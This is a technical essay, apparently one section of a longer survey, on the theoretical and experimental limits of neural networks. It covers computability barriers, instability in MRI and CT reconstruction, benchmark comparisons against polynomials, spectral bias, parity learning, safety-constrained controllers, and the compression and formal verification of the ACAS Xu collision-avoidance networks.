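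An error of 0.000003 would be harmless in most applications, but an error of 0.3 could be disastrous. The theorem shows that there are problems with a barrier at each level, but it does not help an engineer find the level for a particular scanner. The experiment used problems from the classes that the researchers built to show the barrier.

Bastounis and colleagues prove a similar result for the striped target. A small network can match every label if $\delta$ is positive, but if $\delta$ is exactly zero, no network with ten hidden units can match the labels of 33 or more points in successive stripes. An algorithm that has read $x_2$ as zero to a thousand digits still cannot determine whether $\delta$ is zero or positive. For any randomised algorithm and any probability $p$ below one half, there are training sets that some network fits but on which the algorithm fails with probability greater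 than $p$. This result needs only 33 points instead of millions, but it depends on differences too small for any instrument to record.

### Digital hardware and computing time

Holger Boche and colleagues studied the same limits with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) applies this model to inverse problems, which involve recovering an object from indirect measurements. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can compute the loss-minimising weights for a certain shallow network in every case. That result concerns the weights, and two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. The paper notes that its theorem does not rule out approximating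 the function.

Quantization, which restricts numbers to a finite list of values, removes much of the difficulty. Eight bits per number, for example, give 256 possible values, and a computer can read each one exactly. A network of fixed size then has finitely many settings, and a computer could in principle try them all. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024), Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok show that the barriers disappear or shrink in quantized versions of classification and training.

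This gain is limited because rounding can change the problem. If the two coefficients in the example above round to the same value, the computer can solve the rounded problem exactly and still give the wrong answer for the real device. Trying every setting is also infeasible in practice, because a network with 100 eight-bit weights has more than $10^{240}$ possible settings.

Better training methods also have limits. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, 1992) proves that, for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each switching between two values at a threshold, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples. A method that decided this quickly in every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Using a bigger network avoids this difficulty, because a network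 with a few hidden units per example can memorise any consistent training set, but memorising the examples does not make it accurate on new inputs.

Results based on cryptography apply to networks of any size. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), used the fact that anyone with a public encryption key can produce unlimited examples of messages and their encrypted forms. If a learning method could use these examples to predict a hidden message even slightly better than chance, it would break the code. With the secret key, a threshold network of only a few layers can compute the message. So if the codes are secure, no fast method can learn every function that such networks compute, even if it can return any kind of program.

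This affects average error as well as worst-case error, since the learner does hardly better than guessing across the whole domain. But few engineering targets resemble decryption, and the success of training on photographs and speech is good evidence that many useful targets are much easier to learn.

### Tests on medical scans

Medical imaging provides a practical test of instability. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the spatial frequencies that make up an image, and a computed tomography (CT) scanner measures how much X-ray radiation the body absorbs along many lines. Taking fewer measurements makes a scan faster or reduces the radiation dose, and a neural network can then reconstruct the image from the incomplete data. Reconstruction should be easier to stabilise than classification, because the output does not have to change abruptly from one label to another, and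 stable methods already exist.

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020) reports three tests of six networks. In the first, an algorithm searched for a tiny change to the scan that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. In the second, the researchers added small but clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and looked for them in the output. In the third, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which should improve the picture. A dash in the table marks a combination that the article doesn't describe.

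| Network | Tiny worst-case change | Added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Image badly distorted | Preserved | Cannot accept them |
| Deep MRI | Severe false features | Preserved | Better |
| MRI-VN | Misleading false features | Partly degraded | No improvement |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | Badly blurred | Worse |
| Med 50 (CT) | Moderately unstable | – | Worse |
| Ell 50 (CT) | – | Lost completely | Much worse |

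The smallest changes were in one respect the most worrying. With Deep MRI, the smallest change was invisible to the eye but produced false features that looked like plausible anatomy, while the largest produced an image that a clinician could dismiss as nonsense. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in a brain image gradually faded as the change grew, and the result looked like ordinary scanner noise. Ell 50's failure is less surprising because its training images contained only ellipses.

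The worst-case search finds rare inputs by design, so it cannot measure how often they occur in a hospital. To check whether the bad inputs are isolated points, Antun and colleagues added random noise a quarter as large as the smallest Deep MRI perturbation, and the false feature remained. This suggests that a region of inputs causes the false feature, and that ordinary noise and patient movement have some chance of producing an input in that region. Antun and colleagues also acknowledge that large statistical trials might show such failures to be rare enough for safe use.

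Networks also invent details without an attacker. Colbrook reproduces part of the report on the 2020 fastMRI challenge, run by Facebook and New York University, in which radiologists reviewed the reconstructions. One entry created a false blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples, and another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. In some cases, networks turned an abnormality into more normal-looking brain structure. The report's three examples had structural-similarity scores between 0.938 and 0.964, where 1 is a perfect match. The score compares whole images, so a false vessel a few pixels wide hardly lowers it.

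The comparison with older methods is more contested. Antun and colleagues found that sparse reconstruction, the standard alternative, coped well with the perturbations that defeated the networks. But they had designed those perturbations to fool a network, and did not test the older methods on perturbations designed to defeat them. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, reports that Darestani and colleagues found the older methods sensitive to the same kinds of problem and the networks more robust. The tests by Antun and colleagues therefore show that these networks were unstable, but not that replacing them with sparse reconstruction would make patients safer.

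### Stable networks and the conditions they need

A short calculation explains why older methods have the same weakness. Let $A$ be the scanner's measurement process, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two images that differ clearly but produce almost the same measurements. Suppose that a reconstruction method $\Psi$ recovers each of them to within $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\|\Psi(Ax) - \Psi(Ax')\| \ge \|x - x'\| - 2\varepsilon$$

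If two images are 1 unit apart, their measurements are 0.01 apart, and a method recovers each image to within $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then the change of 0.01 in the measurements must change the output by at least 0.8, which is 80 times as much. When there are fewer measurements than pixels, some differences between images, known collectively as the kernel, don't affect the measurements at all. A method that recovers many images accurately will be unstable if the difference between any two of them barely affects the measurements. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) also describes methods that perform excellently on some images and much worse on similar ones.

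A method can be both accurate and stable if it only has to recover images that the scanner can distinguish. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook and colleagues, 2022, preprint version) proves this for sparse images, which a few coefficients at each scale of detail describe almost completely. If clearly different sparse images always give clearly different measurements, an algorithm can construct a FIRENET whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how far the image is from being sparse. The paper also proves that suitable random sampling patterns meet this condition on the measurements with high probability. In tests, FIRENETs remained stable even under perturbations chosen to harm them most.

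*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) responds to the instability tests with a hybrid method that combines a trained network with a sparse-reconstruction step and repeatedly corrects the image against the actual measurements. The paper accepts the theory of Colbrook and colleagues and interprets it as dividing computable networks from uncomputable ones. The correction can remove a false feature only if the feature contradicts the measurements, so the method still relies on assumptions about which images are plausible.

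Later theory also depends on such assumptions. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) proves that suitable networks exist for restricted sets of solutions. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (2026) proves a converse, that a sequence of networks can reach any desired accuracy on a set of solutions only if the problem is conditionally well-posed on that set. This roughly means that small changes in the measurements cannot correspond to large changes in the solution within the set. The paper's positive result applies only when the measurements could have come from a member of the set.

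The images that are important to a doctor may be unusual ones outside the training set. The preprint describes a network trained on ellipses that was fairly stable but almost completely erased a detail that was not in its training images. A network can become stable by treating a small tumour as noise, so a stability test must also check for lost details. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a systematic review, warns that excessive smoothing can hide subtle findings next to the edge of the prostate, and that the risk of invented details rises as scanners take fewer measurements. It recommends similar caution with networks and conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

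The theorems therefore differ in practical relevance. The computability results depend on near-perfect ties or differences below any instrument's precision, so they are weak evidence that a particular scanner will fail. The calculation with two similar measurements doesn't depend on such special cases and applies to any scanner that takes fewer measurements than there are pixels. Engineers can use it on their own equipment by searching for pairs of medically different images that the scanner can barely distinguish.

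## Experiments on functions whose correct values are known

A theorem about the hardest function in a class does not establish how well a trained network approximates an ordinary one. Researchers can measure this by choosing a function with a known formula, training networks on samples of it, and comparing each network's outputs with the formula's values at far more points than they used for training.

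Knowing the target's formula also helps researchers explain a failure. If the samples determine the target and a small network could reproduce it, but the trained network is still wrong, the training method is at fault. Researchers can rarely draw that conclusion from real data, because some labels may be wrong and nobody knows the correct output between the examples.

A drawback of these experiments is that the researcher chooses the target function. Most of the functions in this section have only a few inputs, spread evenly over a box, and exact outputs. Patient records have correlated inputs, recording errors and rare regimes that nobody would think to write into a formula. A failure on a synthetic target proves that a certain training method can fail on a certain kind of relation. Only data from hospitals or power stations can show how often such relations need to be learned there.

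### Trained networks against polynomials

Adcock and Dexter (2020) named the theory-to-practice gap in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*. They compared ReLU networks with polynomials on target functions with one to eight inputs, each between −1 and 1. Most training sets had no more than about 1,000 random points. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 20 units to 20 layers of 800 units.

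The polynomial method, compressed sensing, starts with about 3,000 candidate polynomials and searches for a combination that fits the data while keeping the total size of the coefficients small. The better of two versions penalizes complicated polynomials more heavily, which favors combinations of a few simple terms.

The researchers repeated each test with 20 random training sets and measured the error at up to 1.9 million points. Their score was the relative root-mean-square error:

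$$\varepsilon_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x)-\hat f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,f(x)^2}}$$

An error of 0.001 corresponds to three correct digits. The experiments use this average rather than the maximum error so that one score suits functions with and without jumps. The results below therefore don't measure worst-case error.

| Target | Inputs | Best networks | Compressed sensing | More accurate |
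|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with a ripple | 1 | Improve with depth | Accurate | Similar |
| The same, ten times faster | 1 | Need more samples | Needs more samples | Similar at about 700 samples |
| Very smooth function | 8 | About 3 digits | Nearly 8 digits | Compressed sensing |
| Less smooth function | 8 | Error about 0.004 | Error about 0.02 | Networks |
| Jump from 0 to 1 | 2 and 4 | At most 2 digits | Does not converge | Networks |

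The third target gave the most lopsided result:

$$f(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\cos x_1 + \dots + \cos x_8}{64}\right)$$

This function is nearly flat, with values between 0.88 and 0.94, so a constant equal to its mean would have a relative error of about 0.006. A network with an error of 0.001 is only about six times as accurate as that constant. Making the networks both wider and deeper caused training to break down. The best networks had between 1,000 and 100,000 weights.

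On the fourth target, the polynomials did worse because the function bends sharply in some inputs and hardly at all in others, so describing it takes many polynomials. On the fifth, they failed completely with two or more inputs. The networks did better but were still far less accurate than their size allows. A ReLU network with two layers of weights and only five nonzero weights can approximate the jump with a steep ramp. If its largest weight is $1/\varepsilon$, its root-mean-square error is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so an error of 0.001 needs a weight of about a million. Adcock and Dexter started training with weights close to zero and reduced the step size over time, and they suggest that the algorithm may never reach weights that large. Even the ideal ramp would have a worst-case error of one half.

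Some networks fitted their training points well but were badly wrong between them. One, with 20 layers of 200 units, reached a mean squared loss of $5\times10^{-7}$, or a typical error of 0.0007 at the training points, but its output had a spike near $x = 0.2334$. A network with 800 units per layer had several spikes across the domain. The data contained no noise and the targets had no spikes, so these errors came from the training.

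The training algorithm also mattered. On 750 samples of the first target, plain gradient descent did not reach the required loss within 50,000 passes over the data in any of 20 trials. Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, reached it within 14,000 passes in all 20.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because Adcock and Dexter set the polynomial method's tolerance using the target's true coefficients, which an engineer would not know. They also started every network from the same random seed, so the 20 trials show the effect of different data but not of different starting weights. They tested only fully connected ReLU networks with the squared loss, and they expected some other designs to do better.

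### Smoother networks and stronger guarantees

That expectation soon held on one problem. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Effective At Learning High-Dimensional Hilbert-Valued Functions*, trained surrogates for the solutions of differential equations with adjustable parameters. The networks were competitive with the best polynomial method when they used ReLU units, and they beat it on the problem considered after switching to units that respond along a smooth curve. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that part of the earlier shortfall came from approximating smooth functions with straight pieces.

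The theory also improved, but for an unusual kind of training in which researchers fix the hidden layers by hand to compute polynomials and train only the last layer. This amounts to the polynomial method in another form, so it has the same guarantees and is not expected to do any better. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Near-optimal learning of Banach-valued, high-dimensional functions via deep neural networks*, prove that this approach learns certain very smooth functions about as fast as any method can, even with infinitely many inputs.

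The networks in these proofs can be enormous. If the order of the inputs' importance is unknown, the bound on the width for smooth units is proportional to $m^{3+\log_2 m}$, where $m$ is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, that is about $10^{39}$ units. If the order is known, the bound is proportional to $m^2$, or a million units. Ordinary training, which uses far smaller networks and adjusts every layer, still has no comparable guarantee. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024), a survey by the same group, concludes that this gap has narrowed but persists. It also describes a limit for every method: if infinitely many inputs could matter and there is no rough ordering by importance, no finite number of samples guarantees a small error, even though a short polynomial approximates each of these functions well.

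More recent work concerns inputs outside the range of the training data, where most guarantees become useless. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, prove bounds on the largest error there, for polynomials and for a specially constructed family of networks. Suppose that the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that the network must work between $-\omega$ and $\omega$. For the error to fall roughly in proportion to $1/m$, one version of their condition requires

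$$(\zeta^3 - 1)\,\|b\|_1 < \varepsilon, \qquad \zeta = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}$$

Here $\|b\|_1$ measures the target's total roughness over all its inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed allowance. When the range is 10 per cent wider than the training range, $\zeta^3 - 1$ is about 2.8. When it is 50 per cent wider, $\zeta^3 - 1$ is about 16.9, so the target must be six times smoother than at 10 per cent.

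In experiments, a network that predicted the weight of an aircraft wing and another that predicted fluid flow both became more accurate outside the training range as the number of samples grew, although more slowly than inside it. The theorem covers only functions smooth enough to extend to complex numbers, such as the solutions of many differential equations, so it does not cover a rule with a threshold.

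### Why networks fit slow variation first

A network may take a very long time to fit a fast ripple, even when the samples clearly show it. Two groups reported this independently in 2019, according to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026). One of them, Rahaman and colleagues, introduced the term "spectral bias" for the tendency to fit slow variation before fast variation. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describe their test, in which the target was a sum of ten sine waves of equal height, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network learned the lower frequencies first, regardless of the heights of the waves.

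The usual explanation starts from the errors at the training points, collected in a list $e$. In a very wide network, each weight moves only slightly during training, so the outputs change almost linearly with the weights. Gradient descent in small steps then gives

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K e$$

where $K$ is a fixed table of numbers called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. Some patterns of error keep their shape when multiplied by $K$ and are only scaled, by a factor $\lambda_k$ called an eigenvalue. The size $c_k$ of such a pattern shrinks independently of the others:

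$$c_k(t) = c_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_k t}$$

In standard networks, slowly varying patterns usually have the larger eigenvalues, as *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (2026) explains, so they disappear sooner.

Suppose a target consists of a slow wave of height 1, with $\lambda = 1$, and a fast ripple of height 0.1, with $\lambda = 0.01$. At time 5, less than 1 per cent of the wave's error remains, compared with 95 per cent of the ripple's. The mean squared error has fallen by 99 per cent, from 0.505 to about 0.0045, and its curve looks almost flat. An engineer might well stop training at this point, with the ripple almost entirely missing and a worst-case error of about 0.1. Removing 99 per cent of the ripple's error would take until time 460, compared with 4.6 for the wave.

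This derivation is exact only in the limit of very wide networks, so *Spectral methods* (2026) treats it as an explanation for certain situations. The order in which networks learn frequencies is an experimental result and doesn't depend on the derivation.

Changing the inputs can greatly reduce the bias. Fourier features replace an input $x$ with sines and cosines of $x$ at many frequencies, so the network no longer has to build fast variation from slowly varying functions. In the simplest case, where the output is a weighted sum of these features, their frequencies completely determine $K$, so the designer can choose which patterns the network learns quickly. *Iterative Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-enhanced Features* (2025) reports a test on a differential equation whose starting state was a sum of ten sine waves of equal height. A plain network had difficulty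 fitting the high frequencies, and adding randomly chosen Fourier features made it fit them much better.

The designer still has to choose the frequencies. *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the usual random draws cluster at low frequencies and cover the high ones thinly, so it spaces them on a regular grid. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, let the network learn each frequency's weight. Their method can also add new frequencies after analysing which ones dominate a partly trained solution.

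Faster learning of high frequencies has a drawback when samples are scarce. The waves $\sin(2\pi\cdot 3x)$ and $\sin(2\pi\cdot 23x)$ have identical values at 20 evenly spaced points on an interval of length one, but differ by up to almost 2 between those points. A network with spectral bias will fit the slower wave, which is usually the sensible guess. A network that learns both frequencies equally fast could fit either wave or a mixture. The encoding therefore helps when the samples already capture the fast variation, but it can't make up for missing samples.

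### Parity and the missing gradient

Parity is an extreme case of fast variation. It works like a staircase light with several switches, where flipping any switch turns the light on or off. The light depends on whether the number of switches in the "up" position is odd or even. In the learning problem, only some of the $d$ switches are connected, and the learner must work out which ones from examples that show the switch positions and whether the light is on.

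Write each switch position $x_i$ as 1 or −1, and let $S$ be the set of connected switches. The target is the product

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

Someone who has identified all but one of the connected switches can still only guess the answer, because the remaining switch reverses it half the time. A partly correct solution is therefore no more accurate than a wrong one.

The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change each weight, has the same problem. For a network $N$ and the mean squared loss over all switch positions, the derivative with respect to a weight $w$ is

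$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[N(x)\,g(x)\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)\right], \qquad g = \frac{\partial N}{\partial w}$$

Only the second term depends on which switches are connected. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero. The squares of $\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\,g]$ over all $2^d$ possible sets $S$ therefore sum to $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. When $d = 30$, this fixed total is divided among more than a billion sets, so for a typical set the informative part of the gradient is about $1/\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or one 33,000th, of the typical size of $g$. Estimating the gradient from $n$ examples adds random error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that size, so a single step needs about a billion examples for the signal to be as large as the noise.

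A lack of data or network capacity can't explain this. Forty random examples are enough to identify the right subset of the 30 switches with 99.9 per cent probability, because each wrong subset has only a $2^{-40}$ chance of fitting all forty. Gaussian elimination modulo 2, a standard method for solving linear equations, then finds the right subset almost instantly, provided that every label is correct. A ReLU network with 30 hidden units can also compute the answer, by counting the switches in that subset that are up and passing the count through a zigzag function that alternates between 0 and 1.

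The task is much easier when few switches are connected. If the learner knows that only three of the 30 are connected, there are 4,060 possible sets, and a few thousand examples can reveal a signal. By this calculation, gradient training can succeed on parities of two or three inputs but will stay near 50 per cent accuracy when many inputs matter. Memorising does not help then, because a million examples cover less than 0.1 per cent of the possible inputs.

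Intermediate steps make the function easier to learn. If each example also shows the running answer after the first connected switch, after the second, and so on, each step is a parity of only two things, the previous running answer and one more switch. With 30 switches and the running answer there are only 465 possible pairs, so the gradient at each step carries a usable signal. But whoever supplies the running answers must already know which switches are connected, so the steps provide exactly the information that the gradient lacked. Errors also build up along the chain. If each of 30 steps is right 99 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, all 30 are right only about 74 per cent of the time.

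### When a safety requirement makes the target harder

Few engineers need to learn a parity, but a safety requirement can make an otherwise gentle relation change faster. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, studied this in a controlled system whose state $x_t$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control action and $w_t$ an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind. A task is a table of numbers $Q$ that specifies how costly each kind of deviation is, and another table, $R$, gives the cost of acting. For each task, control theory gives a best controller, a matrix that turns the current state into an action. The ordinary version is best on average, with random disturbances. The safe version is best against the most harmful disturbances of a limited total size. The network's target is the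 mapping from $Q$ to the best controller.

The researchers compare how fast the two mappings change. Under several technical conditions, they prove that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}})$$

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant, the double bars measure the size of a matrix, and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of $A$, $B$ and $R$ line up. In one set of their simulations, $\|B\| = 0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, so the fraction is $0.243/\|A\|$. If $\|A\| = 0.05$, meaning that the system forgets its past state quickly, the safe mapping is at least 4.9 times as steep. If $\|A\| = 0.3$, the fraction is 0.81 and the theorem doesn't establish that the safe mapping is steeper at all.

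In the simulations, the safe mapping was consistently the steeper one, including in random systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers estimated each Lipschitz constant as the largest rate of change between any two sampled tasks. This estimate cannot exceed the true value but may fall below it, so the ratio of two such estimates could be too high or too low.

They then trained networks to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The linear systems had ten state variables. The table gives the networks' average squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's output.

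| Setting | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, learning from controllers | Safe | 0.012% | 12.7% |
| | Ignores safety | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Linear system, learning from actions | Safe | 0.022% | 40.2% |
| | Ignores safety | 0.014% | 0.34% |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids obstacles | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| | Withstands gusts | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| | Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.25% |

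In the first setting, the network was trained on the correct controllers for 64,000 tasks and tested on another 16,000. It fitted the safe controllers about ten times better than the ordinary ones on the training tasks, but on unseen tasks its error was 89 times as large for the safe controllers as for the ordinary ones. A good fit in training therefore did not show that the network had learned the safe mapping. With 20 state variables, the ratio was only about 31, and the network also fitted the safe controllers less well than the ordinary ones in training, so poor fit explains part of the difference in that case.

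The quadcopter had to fly to a given position, either around 25 forbidden cubes or against a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The students learned from flights to 30 positions and were tested on ten others. Their errors on the unseen positions were six to eight times as large with the safe teachers. With the cubes, this may be because two nearby destinations can require routes on opposite sides of an obstacle, whereas a teacher that ignores obstacles flies almost the same path to both.

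In a further test, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from 2024, learned to fill in customer records from a larger model's demonstrations. On unseen kinds of task, 25.9 per cent of its actions differed from those of the safe teacher, and 16.9 per cent differed from those of the teacher that ignored safety. On familiar kinds, the figures were 16.5 and 15.8 per cent. The test counted any difference in wording as an error, so it did not measure how often the model broke a safety rule. Results from a model this small are also weak evidence about current systems.

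All these scores are averages that measure how closely a student copies its teacher, not how often it crashes. The safe controllers for the linear systems came from an iterative approximation, and any numerical noise in it would make the safe mapping look rougher than it is. The theorem covers only linear systems and disturbances, so only the experiment supports the results for obstacles.

Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will solve the problem. They suggest looking for descriptions of tasks and hazards that make the relation between them simpler, much as Fourier features make a rapid oscillation easier to learn. They also recommend treating safety on unseen tasks as a separate problem. If a quadcopter flies accurately to new destinations in open air, that is little evidence that it will avoid obstacles on the way.

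## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking a network against its lookup table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect possible mid-air collisions and advise manoeuvres. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, takes its advice from a very large lookup table that gives the intended output for every input on a fine grid. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the table in much less memory. Because the table is finite, anyone who has it can count all of a network's errors on the grid instead of estimating them from a sample.

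### The table and the 45 networks

The part of ACAS Xu that advises horizontal turns uses seven inputs. The ranges below are those for which the networks were designed.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Distance to the other aircraft, the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| $\theta$ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | Full circle |
| $\psi$ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | Full circle |
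| $v_{\text{own}}$ | Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| $v_{\text{int}}$ | Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| $\tau$ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 to 100 seconds |
| $a_{\text{prev}}$ | Previous advisory | Five options |

The system issues one of five advisories once a second: "clear of conflict", which requires no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees.

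The designers produced the table with a probabilistic model of how an encounter develops from one second to the next. An algorithm works backwards through the model to score every advisory in every state, and the system picks the advisory with the best score. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the designers reduced its size by a factor of 180, but that it still needs over 2 gigabytes. It adds that older certified avionics computers would need a table smaller than about 120 megabytes.

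Julian and his co-authors first trained one network with about 600,000 weights, which needs 2.4 megabytes. With the ordinary squared loss, it reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error can reverse their order. They then increased the penalty for errors that lower the best score or raise the others, and agreement on turns rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. Across all the table's grid points, the network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02 per cent.

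This network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories. The small networks are continuous functions, so they fit a sudden jump in the table poorly. If the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, the table applies a large penalty for ending an alert, and the penalty stops abruptly at that distance. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards with a formula. In simulations, this reduced the rate of near-collisions from 1.85 to 1.56 per 10,000 encounters.

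After one more change to the training, the networks' near-collision rate was 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the difference is about 21 near-collisions, which is less than the expected random variation in a single count of this size. The result supports the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table on average, but not that they are safer. Disagreeing with the table also isn't always harmful. Between grid points, the table uses the nearest entry, while a network's output changes smoothly, and in one simulated encounter the networks avoided a near-collision by alerting seven seconds earlier than the table.

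### Counting errors at the grid points

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the small networks with lookup tables, state by state, in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They separated states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" from those where it is a turn.

| Network | Agreement on "clear of conflict" states | Agreement on states that need a turn |
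|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall average would hide most of this gap. The paper doesn't give the share of each kind of state, so this example assumes that 95 per cent of states are clear of conflict. Network 1 would then agree with the table on 95.7 per cent of all states, while a useless system that always advised "clear of conflict" would score 95 per cent. Half of the network's errors would fall in the 5 per cent of states that need a turn, where an error can kill people and not just cause a needless detour. If 99 per cent of states were clear, the network would score 97.4 per cent, below the useless system's 99 per cent.

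However, the networks were probably not trained on the tables used in this test. Each of the five tables that Boniol and colleagues used has 10 values of $\tau$, 41 of distance, 39 for each angle and 12 for each speed. That makes 89.8 million states per table, or about 449 million across the five. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million, and their networks use nine values of $\tau$. The newer tables follow a standard from December 2020, while the networks were already in use in 2017. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from changes to the table. Such changes would probably matter most near the edges of the alert regions, so they could also explain part of the gap between the two columns. The rate of 90 to 94 per cent that Julian and colleagues found on turns comes from testing a much larger network on the table it was trained on, so it can't be used to work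 out how much of the disagreement is due to the tables.

The comparison has other limits. It covers five of the 45 networks, apparently the ones for $\tau = 0$, and the paper doesn't make clear whether each network was tested only on states with that value. It treats advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one as an error of the same size as advising a right turn instead of a left. It also weights every state on the grid equally, although some are far more common in flight than others. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often these networks would give bad advice in the air, though they are good evidence that an average is the wrong measure for this task.

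### Proving a property by splitting cases

Comparing a network with its lookup table checks only the table's grid points. Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including those between grid points. It either proves that the network's outputs have a stated property throughout the region or finds a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verification method for ReLU networks and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

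The method relies on ReLU units having only two modes. An active unit passes its input on unchanged, and an inactive unit outputs zero. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether any input breaks the rule.

Take a network with two units:

$$y = \rho(x) + \rho(-x), \qquad \rho(t) = \max(0,t)$$

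Suppose $y$ must not exceed 1.2 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output up to 1, so adding the two maximums only proves that $y$ is at most 2. The method therefore splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, $x$ is at least zero, so the second unit outputs zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. No input violates this limit, and the proof needed two cases instead of four because fixing one unit's state also determined the other's.

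Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, each either on or off, which allows $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids most of them by postponing splits, in which it considers a unit's on and off cases separately. It starts with values that may be inconsistent with some of the units, repairs one inconsistency at a time, and splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair it. Each split also narrows the values that other units can take, and splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest. A commercial optimisation program that treated the on-or-off choice as an integer variable solved only three of eight simple test problems within four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, in at most 93 seconds each.

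Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance system might be expected to have:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
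| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Four proved, one refuted, one no answer |

The researchers judged the 35 violations of the second property acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory. The refuted property in the last row was a real error. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or declare the conflict over. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, confirming a discrepancy with the table that had already appeared in simulations.

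The first property took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. Katz and colleagues prove that checking such properties is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network. Reluplex uses ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated rounding error and resets its calculations if the error is too large, but this does not guarantee a correct answer.

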